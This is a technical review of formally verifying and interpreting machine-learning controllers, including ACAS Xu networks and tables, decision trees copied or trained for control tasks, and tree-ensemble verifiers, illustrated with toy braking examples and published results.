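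| | Left | Right | Clear of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First intruder | −1 | −30 | −8 |
| Second intruder | −30 | −1 | −8 |
| Worst score | −30 | −30 | −8 |

ACAS X judges each action by its worst score for either intruder, so it carries on between the two. A table of best actions would give only "left" for the first intruder and "right" for the second, without showing that either turn is dangerous or that a compromise exists. Julian and Kochenderfer kept the scores in their networks for this reason. In a simulation by Julian and colleagues, ten aircraft that combined network scores in this way all stayed at least 5,564 ft apart.

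Without scores, the system also can't average over uncertain positions, interpolate between grid points or adjust its advice in flight. Engineers would need separate rules for choosing another action, and those rules couldn't take into account which alternative is next best.

Training the networks on scores would restore these functions but not the guarantee. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be in either of two positions. The table's scores for "left" and "right" are −1 and −10 in the first position, and −4 and −3 in the second. The averages are −2.5 and −6.5, so the table's advice is "left". A network's scores are −5 and −6 in the first position, and −5 and −3 in the second. It has the same best action as the table in each position, so the Safety Net stores no error. But its averages are −5 and −4.5, so its advice is "right".

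To rule this out, the store would have to include every point where a score is wrong by more than a small tolerance, which could be a large share of the grid. The scores in the first ACAS Xu network by Julian and colleagues had a typical error of 0.92, enough to reverse many close decisions.

### From the simplified systems to ACAS X

The DLR researchers warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for certified ACAS X equipment. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 ft/min, compared with 10,000 in the standard, and has nine advisories instead of about 14. Both systems also reduce the previous advisory to a single number, while the standards record more detail, such as its direction and strength and any coordination with the other aircraft.

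A grid with similar spacing over the standard's full range would have more than a billion points for each ACAS Xu network. The researchers expect the Safety Net's error table to grow because more points mean more errors to store, and its networks to grow because more complicated advice requires larger ones.

The actual ACAS Xu tables use a much coarser grid than that. Boniol and colleagues compressed tables with about 450 million states, and storing the best action for each state at three bits would take about 170 MB. If networks matched these tables as often as Damour and colleagues' networks matched theirs, about 20 million errors would remain. Storing these errors at four bytes each would take about 80 MB, so the Safety Net would save about half the memory of the plain table. If the networks were right as often as in HCAS, the errors would take only about 6 MB. The memory a Safety Net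 could save on the real system therefore depends mainly on how accurately networks can learn the certified tables, which a test on HCAS and VCAS cannot show.

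## Decision trees as controllers

A decision tree can be much smaller than a lookup table, because one leaf can replace thousands of neighbouring entries that share an action. Unlike a Safety Net, it doesn't need a neural network alongside it. Its outputs are easy to check, but it is harder to obtain a tree that controls the system well and to prove how the system will behave over time.

### Boxes and linear-time checks

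Each threshold test cuts a box of inputs into two smaller boxes. The four tests of the toy braking tree cut its full range of inputs into five boxes, one for each leaf:

| Leaf | Closing speed | Distance | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0–5 m/s | 0–10 m | brake |
| B | 0–5 m/s | 10–40 m | carry on |
| C | 5–20 m/s | 0–20 m | brake |
| D | 5–10 m/s | 20–40 m | carry on |
| E | 10–20 m/s | 20–40 m | brake |

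Suppose the sensors report 25 m and 8 m/s. This falls in leaf D, so the controller carries on. An engineer can use the boxes to work out how large a measurement error would change that decision. It would take a distance error of 15 m to reach leaf A, a distance error of 5 m to reach leaf C, or a speed error of 2 m/s to reach leaf E. The decision therefore stays the same as long as the distance error is below 2 m and the speed error is below 2 m/s.

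*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can do this calculation for any single tree in time linear in the number of nodes (tests and leaves), because it visits each node once. For an ensemble of trees, the problem is NP-complete.

The boxes are also useful for closed-loop proofs. Suppose the gap is between 20 and 24 m and the closing speed is between 8 and 12 m/s. The tree's threshold at 10 m/s splits the speed range in two. Below 10 m/s the controller does not brake, and half a second later the gap is 15 to 20 m and the speed is still 8 to 10 m/s. Above 10 m/s it brakes. If the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², half a second later the gap is 15 to 20 m and the speed is 6 to 8 m/s. The verifier then applies the tree to each new box, and continues until it finds a possible collision or reaches a time limit.

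The new boxes are slightly too large. A car that carries on and ends up 20 m away must have been closing at 8 m/s, but the box also includes 20 m at 10 m/s. As in the HCAS proof, a predicted collision may therefore be a false alarm. With five leaves, each box can also become five at every step, which would make nearly ten million after ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and limits the growth by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action.

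Even for the simplest tree, the calculation needs a model of the physical system, which here is a formula for how the brakes slow the car.

### What each way of obtaining a tree guarantees

Engineers can copy a decision tree from another controller or train one from scratch, and this choice determines what they know about the tree before they verify it.

| Method | What is guaranteed before verification |
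| --- | --- |
| Imitate a trained network | Nothing, even if the network has been proved safe |
| Convert a network exactly | Any property proved for the network |
| Convert a proven table exactly | Any property proved for the table |
| Simplify a controller within a tolerance | Performance in the model within that tolerance of the best possible |
| Train a tree directly, or prune one using test runs | Nothing beyond the results of the test runs |

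### Imitating a network with VIPER

Trees are hard to train because a small change to one threshold can abruptly change the action for many inputs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore introduces VIPER, a method that first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to copy it.

The simplest way to copy a network would be to record what it does and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree's small mistakes would soon lead to situations that the network never got into, and the recording would contain no examples of what to do there. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree act as well:

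1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample of the data in which the states where mistakes are costly appear more often, and fit a new tree to the sample.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, and keep the tree that performs best.

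The weight of a state *s* in the third step is the difference between its best and worst scores:

weight(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

VIPER weights each state by the difference between the scores of its best and worst actions. If the two actions in a state score 100 and 99, the weight is 1. If they score 100 and 0, the weight is 100, and the state is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample used to train the tree. Most of the tree's leaves then cover situations where a wrong action would be disastrous. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while an older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

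Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the ball moves in the original Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They checked only how far the inputs could shift before the tree's action changed. The check took less than three seconds for each of five game states. On a network trained for the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The gap would probably be smaller today, since current verifiers take seconds on ACAS Xu queries that took Reluplex hours.

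They also wrote a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball follows known equations. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that the tree never misses, they considered every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and moves at or above a minimum vertical speed. If the paddle always returns such a ball within 40 steps, the same argument applies to every later bounce.

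The proof failed because Z3, a general-purpose solver, found that the paddle can move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, so the copying introduced it. A property proved for a network may therefore not hold for a tree that imitates it.

Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair the system either by adding a single test at the top of the tree, which selects a safer action in the affected region, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never misses.

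The other main task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. The proof uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

Bringing the pole back to rest in the middle is harder than keeping it up, and neither the network nor its tree could do it reliably. The researchers therefore copied a tree from a conventional controller, with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. They proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree returns the system to balance from any start where the position, the angle and both speeds are within 0.03 of zero. This proof also uses an approximation of the equations, though a more accurate one.

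### Checking cart-pole for longer

Checking a controller for only ten steps can miss some failures. König and colleagues trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER, chose three with near-perfect rewards and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up for 200 steps. All three passed the first ten steps, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for the full 200.

For two of the trees, the researchers found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states, so a thousand random test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault.

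### Converting a network exactly

A tree can match a ReLU network exactly if its tests may combine several inputs. The toy braking network, for example, has one unit that switches on when the speed exceeds 5 m/s. Testing for that first gives a tree with two simple branches:

- speed 5 m/s or less: brake if the distance is under 10 m
- speed over 5 m/s: brake if the distance is less than the car would travel in two seconds

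Apart from rounding errors, this tree and the network give the same answer for every input, so a proof about one applies to the other. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) automate the conversion in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. Their program splits on one unit at a time and omits branches that no input can reach. It converted each of their test networks in under a minute.

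The regions in such a tree are no longer boxes, because a test like "distance less than twice the speed" cuts diagonally, so a verifier has to use linear programming or a similar method. Even so, the conversion made closed-loop verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On cart-pole, verification was at most twice as fast.

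Those timings are for a method that approximates the reachable states every step or two. When Chang and colleagues tried to verify a whole cart-pole run in one exact query, they could not verify either the networks or the trees beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds.

### Converting a proven table

Some design tools produce a controller that is already proven to meet its specification. They divide the possible states into a grid and record, for each cell, the actions that keep the system within that specification. The result is a large table, which the tool *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) converts into a decision tree.

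At each node, the tool picks the test that best separates states with different actions. It keeps splitting until all the states in each leaf have the same action. As with the HCAS and VCAS networks, the aim is to memorise the table, which already contains every case. According to *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which describes a later version, the tree therefore keeps any property that the original controller satisfies. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so the tool builds a reasonably small one instead.

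The tree can shrink much further when the table allows several actions in the same state. The tool then keeps only one, preferring the action allowed most often among the states it is trying to group together. The proof still permits every remaining action.

| Controller | Table entries | Leaves if all allowed actions are kept | Leaves with one action per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
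| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | – |

The heating tree tests the temperature in only two of the ten rooms, so the other eight need no sensors. The tiny cruise-control tree revealed that the controller slowed the car down when the car ahead was far away. Ashok and colleagues traced this mistake to a bug in the model of the system. The proof was valid for that model, but the model did not describe what the designers intended.

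The aircraft table allows only one action in each state, so the tool could not choose among actions to make the tree smaller. The tree has more than one leaf for every five table entries. An exact tree for ACAS Xu would be hard to simplify for the same reason, because it would have to reproduce the best advisory in every state. The smaller trees that Julian and colleagues tried in 2018 were not exact.

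The exact graphs that Boniol and colleagues built for ACAS Xu are closely related to decision trees. The size of these graphs depends heavily on the order of the tests. One had 902,180 nodes before a program reordered the tests and nearly halved that number. Ashok and colleagues compared graphs of this kind with exact trees on their own examples and found that neither was consistently smaller.

### Giving up a little performance

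An exact tree has to reproduce even decisions that hardly ever matter. With the tool *dtControl 2+ε*, which Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues released in July 2026, an engineer can set a limit, ε, on how much performance the tree may lose. If the best possible controller reaches its goal with probability 0.95 and ε is 0.01, the tree must reach it with probability at least 0.94.

The tool works on Markov decision processes. It first calculates the best possible result and removes states where the choice of action makes little or no difference, such as those that the controller never reaches. Then it builds a tree and tries to cut branches. A separate program, the Storm model checker, calculates how well the smaller tree performs in the model. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool simplifies less.

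In one example, a robot crosses a hillside with obstacles and has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south at each move. The exact tree had 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduced it to 21 with no loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduced it to five. The final tree sends the robot up to the top edge, across to the side and down.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, keeping the smallest tree from 12 settings for each. On 12 of the benchmarks, that tree was less than a hundredth the size of the one from dtControl 2. With ε at 0.01, 30 of the trees had at most 15 nodes and 18 had only one. Most of this reduction did not require a large loss, since 28 trees had at most 15 nodes even with ε at one in a million.

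The largest drop was from 171,373 nodes to one, in a model of several processes competing for a shared resource. One simple rule was enough to reach the goal in that model, and the other choices didn't matter.

A tolerance that seems small can be far too large for a safety-critical system. In the first simulations by Julian and colleagues, the ACAS Xu table had about 1.5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, and an ε of 0.01 would allow another 100. The guarantee also applies only when the system starts in the model's initial state. The tool ignores states that are unreachable from there in the model, so the tree may output any action if the real system ends up in one.

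### Training and pruning trees directly

A copied tree is usually limited by the quality of the original controller. Vos and Verwer (2024) avoid this in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* by training the tree directly. Their program starts with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability. In each round, it runs the tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then raises the target probabilities of those actions and fits a new tree to the targets. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree it has found, with one fixed action in each leaf.

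The researchers compared these trees with VIPER's trees and two types of network on 17 tasks, limiting every tree to 16 leaves. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) for six of the tasks.

| Task | Trained directly | Copied with VIPER | Better network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 414 | 444 | 599 |
| Pendulum | −628 | −207 | −149 |
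| Navigation in three dimensions | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

VIPER failed at navigation because the network it copied had also failed. On the frozen lake task, where the network did well, VIPER's tree was much better than the directly trained one. Neither method of producing a tree is better overall. Vos and Verwer leave verification to future work.

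Pruning starts with a large tree and removes the parts that contribute least. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copy networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their program counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and runs the tree again. If the average reward falls too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing fewer.

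Before pruning, the trees nearly matched the networks on simple tasks, with an average reward of 488 on cart-pole against the network's 500. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the tree's reward was only 5,023, against the network's 8,898. Pruning the cart-pole tree to six leaves did not reduce its performance, but on a spacecraft-landing task, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average reward from 237 to 206.

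Pruning a tree by usage counts is risky for safety, because a controller seldom uses the branches that handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. But a fault like the one in the cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would hardly change the average reward, so a pruned tree needs a new proof.

König and colleagues combine direct training with verification. When the verifier finds a box of states that may violate the specification, their program traces that box back to an earlier point in the run. Half of the new training runs start from such points so that the tree learns to avoid the violation. The verifier then checks the retrained tree.

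In a test on a version of MountainCar, none of the 12 decision trees passed verification at first. Each tree was then retrained five times with counterexamples, and 53 of the 60 attempts produced a tree proven to get the car out of the valley within 200 steps from every permitted start. Retraining without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts.

On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 attempts. Cart-pole has only four state variables, and MountainCar has two.

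## Verifying ensembles of trees

When a single decision tree is too inaccurate, developers often train many trees and add up their scores. A verifier then has to account for combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Sixty-four combinations and sixteen boxes

Each of the three toy trees below tests the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed, so it has four leaves. "Close" and "slow" mean below that tree's own thresholds. The controller brakes if the three scores add up to more than zero.

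| Tree | Thresholds | Close, slow | Close, fast | Far, slow | Far, fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 m, 5 m/s | −1 | +2 | −5 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 m, 10 m/s | +3 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | 30 m, 15 m/s | +1 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Taking one leaf from each tree gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but no input can satisfy the conditions of most of them. For example, a car can't close at under 5 m/s, as one leaf of tree 1 requires, and also at 10 m/s or more, as one leaf of tree 2 requires. The thresholds divide distance and speed into four bands each, so only 16 combinations can occur. Each one corresponds to a box of inputs with a single total score.

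The rule that the controller must brake at every distance under 10 m concerns four of these boxes:

- under 5 m/s: −1 + 3 + 1 = 3
- from 5 to under 10 m/s: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6
- from 10 to under 15 m/s: 2 − 1 + 1 = 2
- 15 m/s or more: 2 − 1 + 2 = 3

All four totals are positive, so the rule holds. Adding up each tree's lowest "close" score gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is a false alarm.

Few combinations are possible here because the trees share inputs. If each tree tested two inputs of its own, all 64 combinations could occur. A hundred such trees would have 4¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁶⁰.

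### Why the problem is NP-complete

Chen and colleagues credit the proof of NP-completeness to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016). As with ReLU networks, verification is hard because the model can encode NP-complete puzzles. A tree with three tests and four leaves can act as a logical "or", scoring 1 if at least one of three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. A puzzle made of 100 of these "or" clauses becomes an ensemble of 100 trees, whose scores add up to 100 only if the input solves the puzzle.

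Even trees with a single test can be hard to verify if changes to different inputs share a budget. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves this using trees that each test a different input. Suppose shifting four inputs by 3, 5, 8 and 9 respectively raises the total score by the same amounts. An attacker who can shift the inputs by at most 16 in total, and needs to raise the score by at least 16, has to find numbers on the list that add up to exactly 16, such as 3, 5 and 8. This is easy for four numbers, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers.

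Ensembles of trees with one test each are easy to verify if each input can shift independently, as when every sensor has its own error. A program can find the worst value of each input separately and add up the results. This doesn't work for deeper trees, because one tree can test several inputs.

### Listing the combinations that can occur

The most direct method is to list every combination of leaves. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that goes through the trees in turn and tracks the box of inputs that fits the leaves chosen so far. If the box becomes empty, VoTE drops that combination and all its continuations. In the toy ensemble, the "close, slow" leaf of tree 1 rules out both "fast" leaves of tree 2, so VoTE never combines those pairs with tree 3.

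The researchers tested VoTE on ensembles that predict from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For 3,000 test cases, it checked whether the prediction could change if every input shifted by up to 5 per cent. The check took about nine minutes for 25 boosted trees up to 15 tests deep, and 42 minutes for a random forest of 25 trees up to 20 tests deep. Adding noisy examples to the forest's training data gave its trees more branches, and the same check then took almost 15 hours.

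The original forest predicted 94.5 per cent of the test cases correctly, but exact verification, which was feasible for this forest, showed that its prediction was both correct and stable in only 29.6 per cent.

On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, VoTE could list every combination for four trees that were ten tests deep, but the researchers stopped the run for five trees after 72 hours. The trees rarely tested the same pixels, so VoTE could rule out few combinations as contradictory. It could still check 300 shallower boosted trees in 26 minutes when the researchers allowed changes only within one 5 × 5 pixel window at a time.

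VoTE adds up the scores with the same precision and in the same way as the software libraries that trained the trees, so its results account for rounding, unlike those of most network verifiers.

### Cliques of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a search through a graph. Each leaf becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination of leaves, one from every tree, is then a clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to each other.

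This works because, if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of them share a common region. Other shapes lack this property. Three circles, for example, can overlap in pairs without having any point in common.

Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification of *K* trees with up to *n* leaves each and *d* inputs takes time at most proportional to the smaller of *n*ᴷ and (2*Kn*)ᵈ. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, *n*ᴷ is about 10¹⁵⁰, while (2*Kn*)ᵈ is about 41 million for two inputs and 10¹⁹ for five. For a fixed number of inputs, the time is polynomial in the size of the ensemble, but it can still be far too long.

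Their practical method therefore merges a few trees at a time. In the toy ensemble, merging trees 1 and 2 for distances under 10 m gives three possible pairs of leaves, with scores of 2, 5 and 1. The lowest pair score is 1 and the lowest score in tree 3 is also 1, so the total is at least 2. This proves the rule without combining all three trees. For a larger ensemble, the program can merge the groups again to tighten the bound, or stop and report the current bound.

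Chen and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of 4 to 1,000 boosted trees. For each test case, they calculated how far the inputs could shift with no risk of changing the ensemble's output. On particle-physics data with 28 inputs and 300 trees, this took 1.3 seconds per case, compared with 68 minutes for an exact method based on integer programming. The faster method guaranteed only 79 per cent of the true safe distance on average, and between 66 and 100 per cent across nine datasets. Merging all the trees would give the exact distance but can take exponential time.

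### A search that can stop at any time

Merging a hundred trees completely takes seven rounds of pairing, but each round can be much harder than the last, so the program often stalls early. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a tool that replaces these few large rounds with many small steps.

Veritas chooses one leaf at a time and estimates the most extreme total that could follow. To look for a violation of the 10 m rule, it would search for the lowest total:

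1. If tree 1 is in its "slow" leaf, the speed is under 5 m/s, so trees 2 and 3 must contribute +3 and +1. The total is 3.
2. If tree 1 is in its "fast" leaf, the lowest scores still available are −1 and +1. The total is at least 2.

Both figures are positive, so the rule holds after a single step. In a larger ensemble, Veritas would continue from the partial combination with the lowest estimate. It also looks early on for complete combinations, which correspond to real inputs. The search therefore produces two limits that move towards each other, one from the estimates and one from the worst input found so far. A developer can stop as soon as the estimates rule out a violation or the search finds an input that breaks the rule.

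For 50 boosted trees trained on handwritten digits, Veritas found the exact distance to the nearest misclassified picture in 99 per cent of trials. It reached the merging method's best bound faster than that method did in 98 per cent of the calculations, and over 1,000 times faster in 59 per cent.

Devos and colleagues then generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and allowing 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Veritas found exact solutions to three to five times as many problems as the merging method did, but left many unsolved. On the particle-physics data, the gap between the lower and upper limits was still more than half the upper limit in 31 per cent of problems.

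### Questions about every input

Verifying an ensemble for small shifts around a known input is relatively easy, because the shifted inputs can't reach most of the leaves. A specification that covers the whole range of inputs involves many more combinations of leaves. Recent studies have concentrated on this harder problem.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for glitches, where the output changes and then changes back as one input rises slightly. A controller with a glitch might brake at 19.9 m and 20.1 m but not at 20 m. They prove that finding glitches is NP-complete even when trees are at most four tests deep. Their tool still solved most problems within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with a depth of eight and hundreds of inputs.

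The tool found glitches in almost every model tested. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) checks ensembles that use four inputs to predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Kumar wrote four specifications, including that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. An ordinary boosted ensemble with 82.5 per cent accuracy violated all four specifications.

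A verifier can prove the rule about shaking by checking the trees one at a time, because if no single tree's score falls as the shaking gets stronger, the total cannot fall either. Kumar also trained an ensemble whose trees all had to obey this rule, which reduced its accuracy to 69.3 per cent. The ensemble still violated specifications that combine several inputs, such as one for sites with weak shaking far from a riverbank or other open slope.

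One counterexample doesn't show how widespread a fault is. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate how many regions of the input space contain a case where changing selected inputs substantially changes the output. Counting these regions is harder than finding one, and their tests used at most 100 trees with a depth of six.

### Training ensembles for a fast proof

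Developers can also train the ensemble so that the trees don't interfere with each other. Interference can make it misleading to check each tree separately. Suppose three trees vote on an input with the value 11, which may shift by up to 2. Tree 1 votes correctly above 10, tree 2 up to 12 and tree 3 up to 17. A shift to 9 makes tree 1 wrong and a shift to 13 makes tree 2 wrong, but no allowed shift makes both wrong, so the majority is always right. A program that checked each tree separately would count two vulnerable trees and wrongly report that the majority could be wrong.

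*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) prevents such conflicts with a "large-spread" condition. If each input may shift by up to *k*, thresholds for the same input in different trees must be more than 2*k* apart. Each input can then cross thresholds in at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. The verifier can check each tree separately and count how many could be wrong at once, which takes polynomial time.

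Their program trains such an ensemble by starting with an ordinary random forest, selecting trees with few conflicts and moving the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. The 2024 method for boosted trees instead prevents each new tree from using thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. The table gives results for the largest independent shifts tested in each study. The times are for boosted ensembles of the same size on 500 test cases.

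| Dataset | Voting trees: ordinary accuracy | Large-spread accuracy | Boosted trees: ordinary accuracy | Large-spread accuracy | Boosted trees: ordinary checking time | Large-spread checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing pictures | 96% | 92% | 97% | 97% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 3 s | 3 s |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 2,142 s | 4 s |
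| Malware | 98% | 88% | – | – | – | – |

The voting ensembles in the table had 101 trees. Checking the whole test set of handwritten digits took 129 seconds with the large-spread ensemble. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 pictures unresolved.

Boosting largely removed the loss of accuracy, possibly because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. But the polynomial-time proof for boosted trees applies only when each input can shift independently. When the inputs share a limit on how far they can shift, the problem is still NP-hard, although the 2024 tool checked 500 cases in eight seconds or less in those tests too.

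The condition suits models with many inputs, such as the 254 to 784 in these datasets, and is much more restrictive for a controller with only a few. If the distance runs from 0 to 40 m and the sensor may be wrong by 1 m, thresholds in different trees must be more than 2 m apart, so at most 20 trees can test the distance. The fast proof also covers only shifts of up to *k* around a known input. It does not extend to the 10 m rule, because that rule's range is wide enough to include thresholds from many trees.

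### Ensembles and ReLU networks compared

In the worst case, finding a counterexample is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks. With few inputs, an ensemble has a structural advantage because its regions are boxes, which are easier to check than a network's slanted regions. If 100 trees each test distance once and speed once, they divide the inputs into at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 boxes. A deep ReLU network has no comparable limit, because the number of linear pieces can double with every layer, even with one input.

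The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, as in the small ACAS Xu networks, 100 trees that test each input once could produce about ten billion boxes. Network verifiers have bounds good enough to settle the standard queries on those networks in seconds. Ensembles need similarly good bounds, and VoTE, which lacked them, failed with five trees.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) states that exact verification is generally possible for tree models, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks. Those networks are much larger than the tree models, however, and an exact verifier can run out of time on even a modest ensemble. One such verifier, SILVA, could not settle 166 of about 4,200 digit pictures within ten minutes each, although the forest had only 101 trees and distinguished only 2s from 6s.

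Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted in 2019 that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and verification. A developer choosing between an ensemble and a small neural network therefore has to train both and try to prove that each meets the same specification.

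## Whether deep trees and large ensembles stay transparent

Engineers often choose decision trees because people can read them and computers can check them. How much a person has to read depends on the purpose. An accident investigator who knows what the sensors reported only needs to trace one decision. A test engineer may have to predict the controller's output by hand for a new input, or work out whether it would have braked if the car ahead had been 5 m closer. A reviewer who wants to know every situation in which the controller brakes has to understand the whole model. A large tree can therefore be transparent enough for the investigator but not for the reviewer.

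### Deep trees and small networks

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A binary tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves, and one with 20 has more than a million. The exact tree that dtControl built for an aircraft controller has 456,929 leaves. An investigator could follow any decision in about 19 tests if that tree were perfectly balanced, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

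Lipton therefore argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The rule "brake when the gap is less than 10 m or less than the distance travelled in two seconds" completely describes the toy braking network. But trained networks are rarely so easy to summarise, and Bollig's example shows that even three ReLU units can be hard to interpret.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared trees and networks without human readers. They trained about 40,000 small controllers and rewrote a selection as step-by-step programs. They used the time a program took to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole model. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by time, but a network could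 be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best balance of simplicity and performance came from a network on a spacecraft-landing task and from a tree on Pong.

Both measures describe a computer's work, and a person may find ten comparisons much easier than ten multiplications of decimals. The results therefore make Lipton's argument plausible but don't prove that it holds for human readers.

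### Tests that don't affect the decision

People can misread even a short path. Suppose the car ahead is 30 m away and the closing speed is 12 m/s. The toy braking tree checks that the speed is at least 5 m/s, the distance is at least 20 m, and the speed is at least 10 m/s, then brakes. The tree also brakes at this speed when the distance is under 20 m, through a different leaf, so a speed of at least 10 m/s is enough and the other two tests are irrelevant. An investigator who saw only the first path might wrongly conclude that the distance contributed to the decision.

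The leaf for low speeds and short distances has the same problem. Its path is "speed under 5 m/s and distance under 10 m", but the speed test is unnecessary because the tree brakes under 10 m at any speed. A reviewer won't find that rule on any single path and has to combine two leaves to confirm it.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) call a path redundant if it tests at least one input that could take any value without changing the output. By this definition, two of the toy tree's five paths are redundant.

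For some functions, redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose an alarm must sound if any of ten sensors trips. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, it outputs "alarm" if that sensor has tripped and otherwise has to check the other nine in the same way. The longest path to "alarm" therefore tests all ten sensors, although the last one alone is enough to set off the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes the function correctly, including the smallest, has such a path.

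Redundant paths are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues found that 55 to 75 per cent of paths were redundant in published trees from methods designed to find the best small tree. One path tested five inputs when two were enough. Some trees trained on larger datasets had a path with over seven times as many irrelevant inputs as relevant ones. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports a redundant path even in a textbook example with two tests and three leaves.

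Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if the term means that their explanations are short. A path with redundant tests is still a correct explanation, though, and a program can shorten it in polynomial time. The program drops one input from the path and checks whether any leaf with a different action now fits the remaining tests. If none does, the input was irrelevant. But the investigator then has to rely on the program's explanation as well as on the tree.

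### Explanations that a computer can find quickly

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work, in the worst case, to answer questions about its decisions. These questions include which inputs are enough to guarantee a decision (a sufficient reason) and how few inputs must change to alter it (a minimum change).

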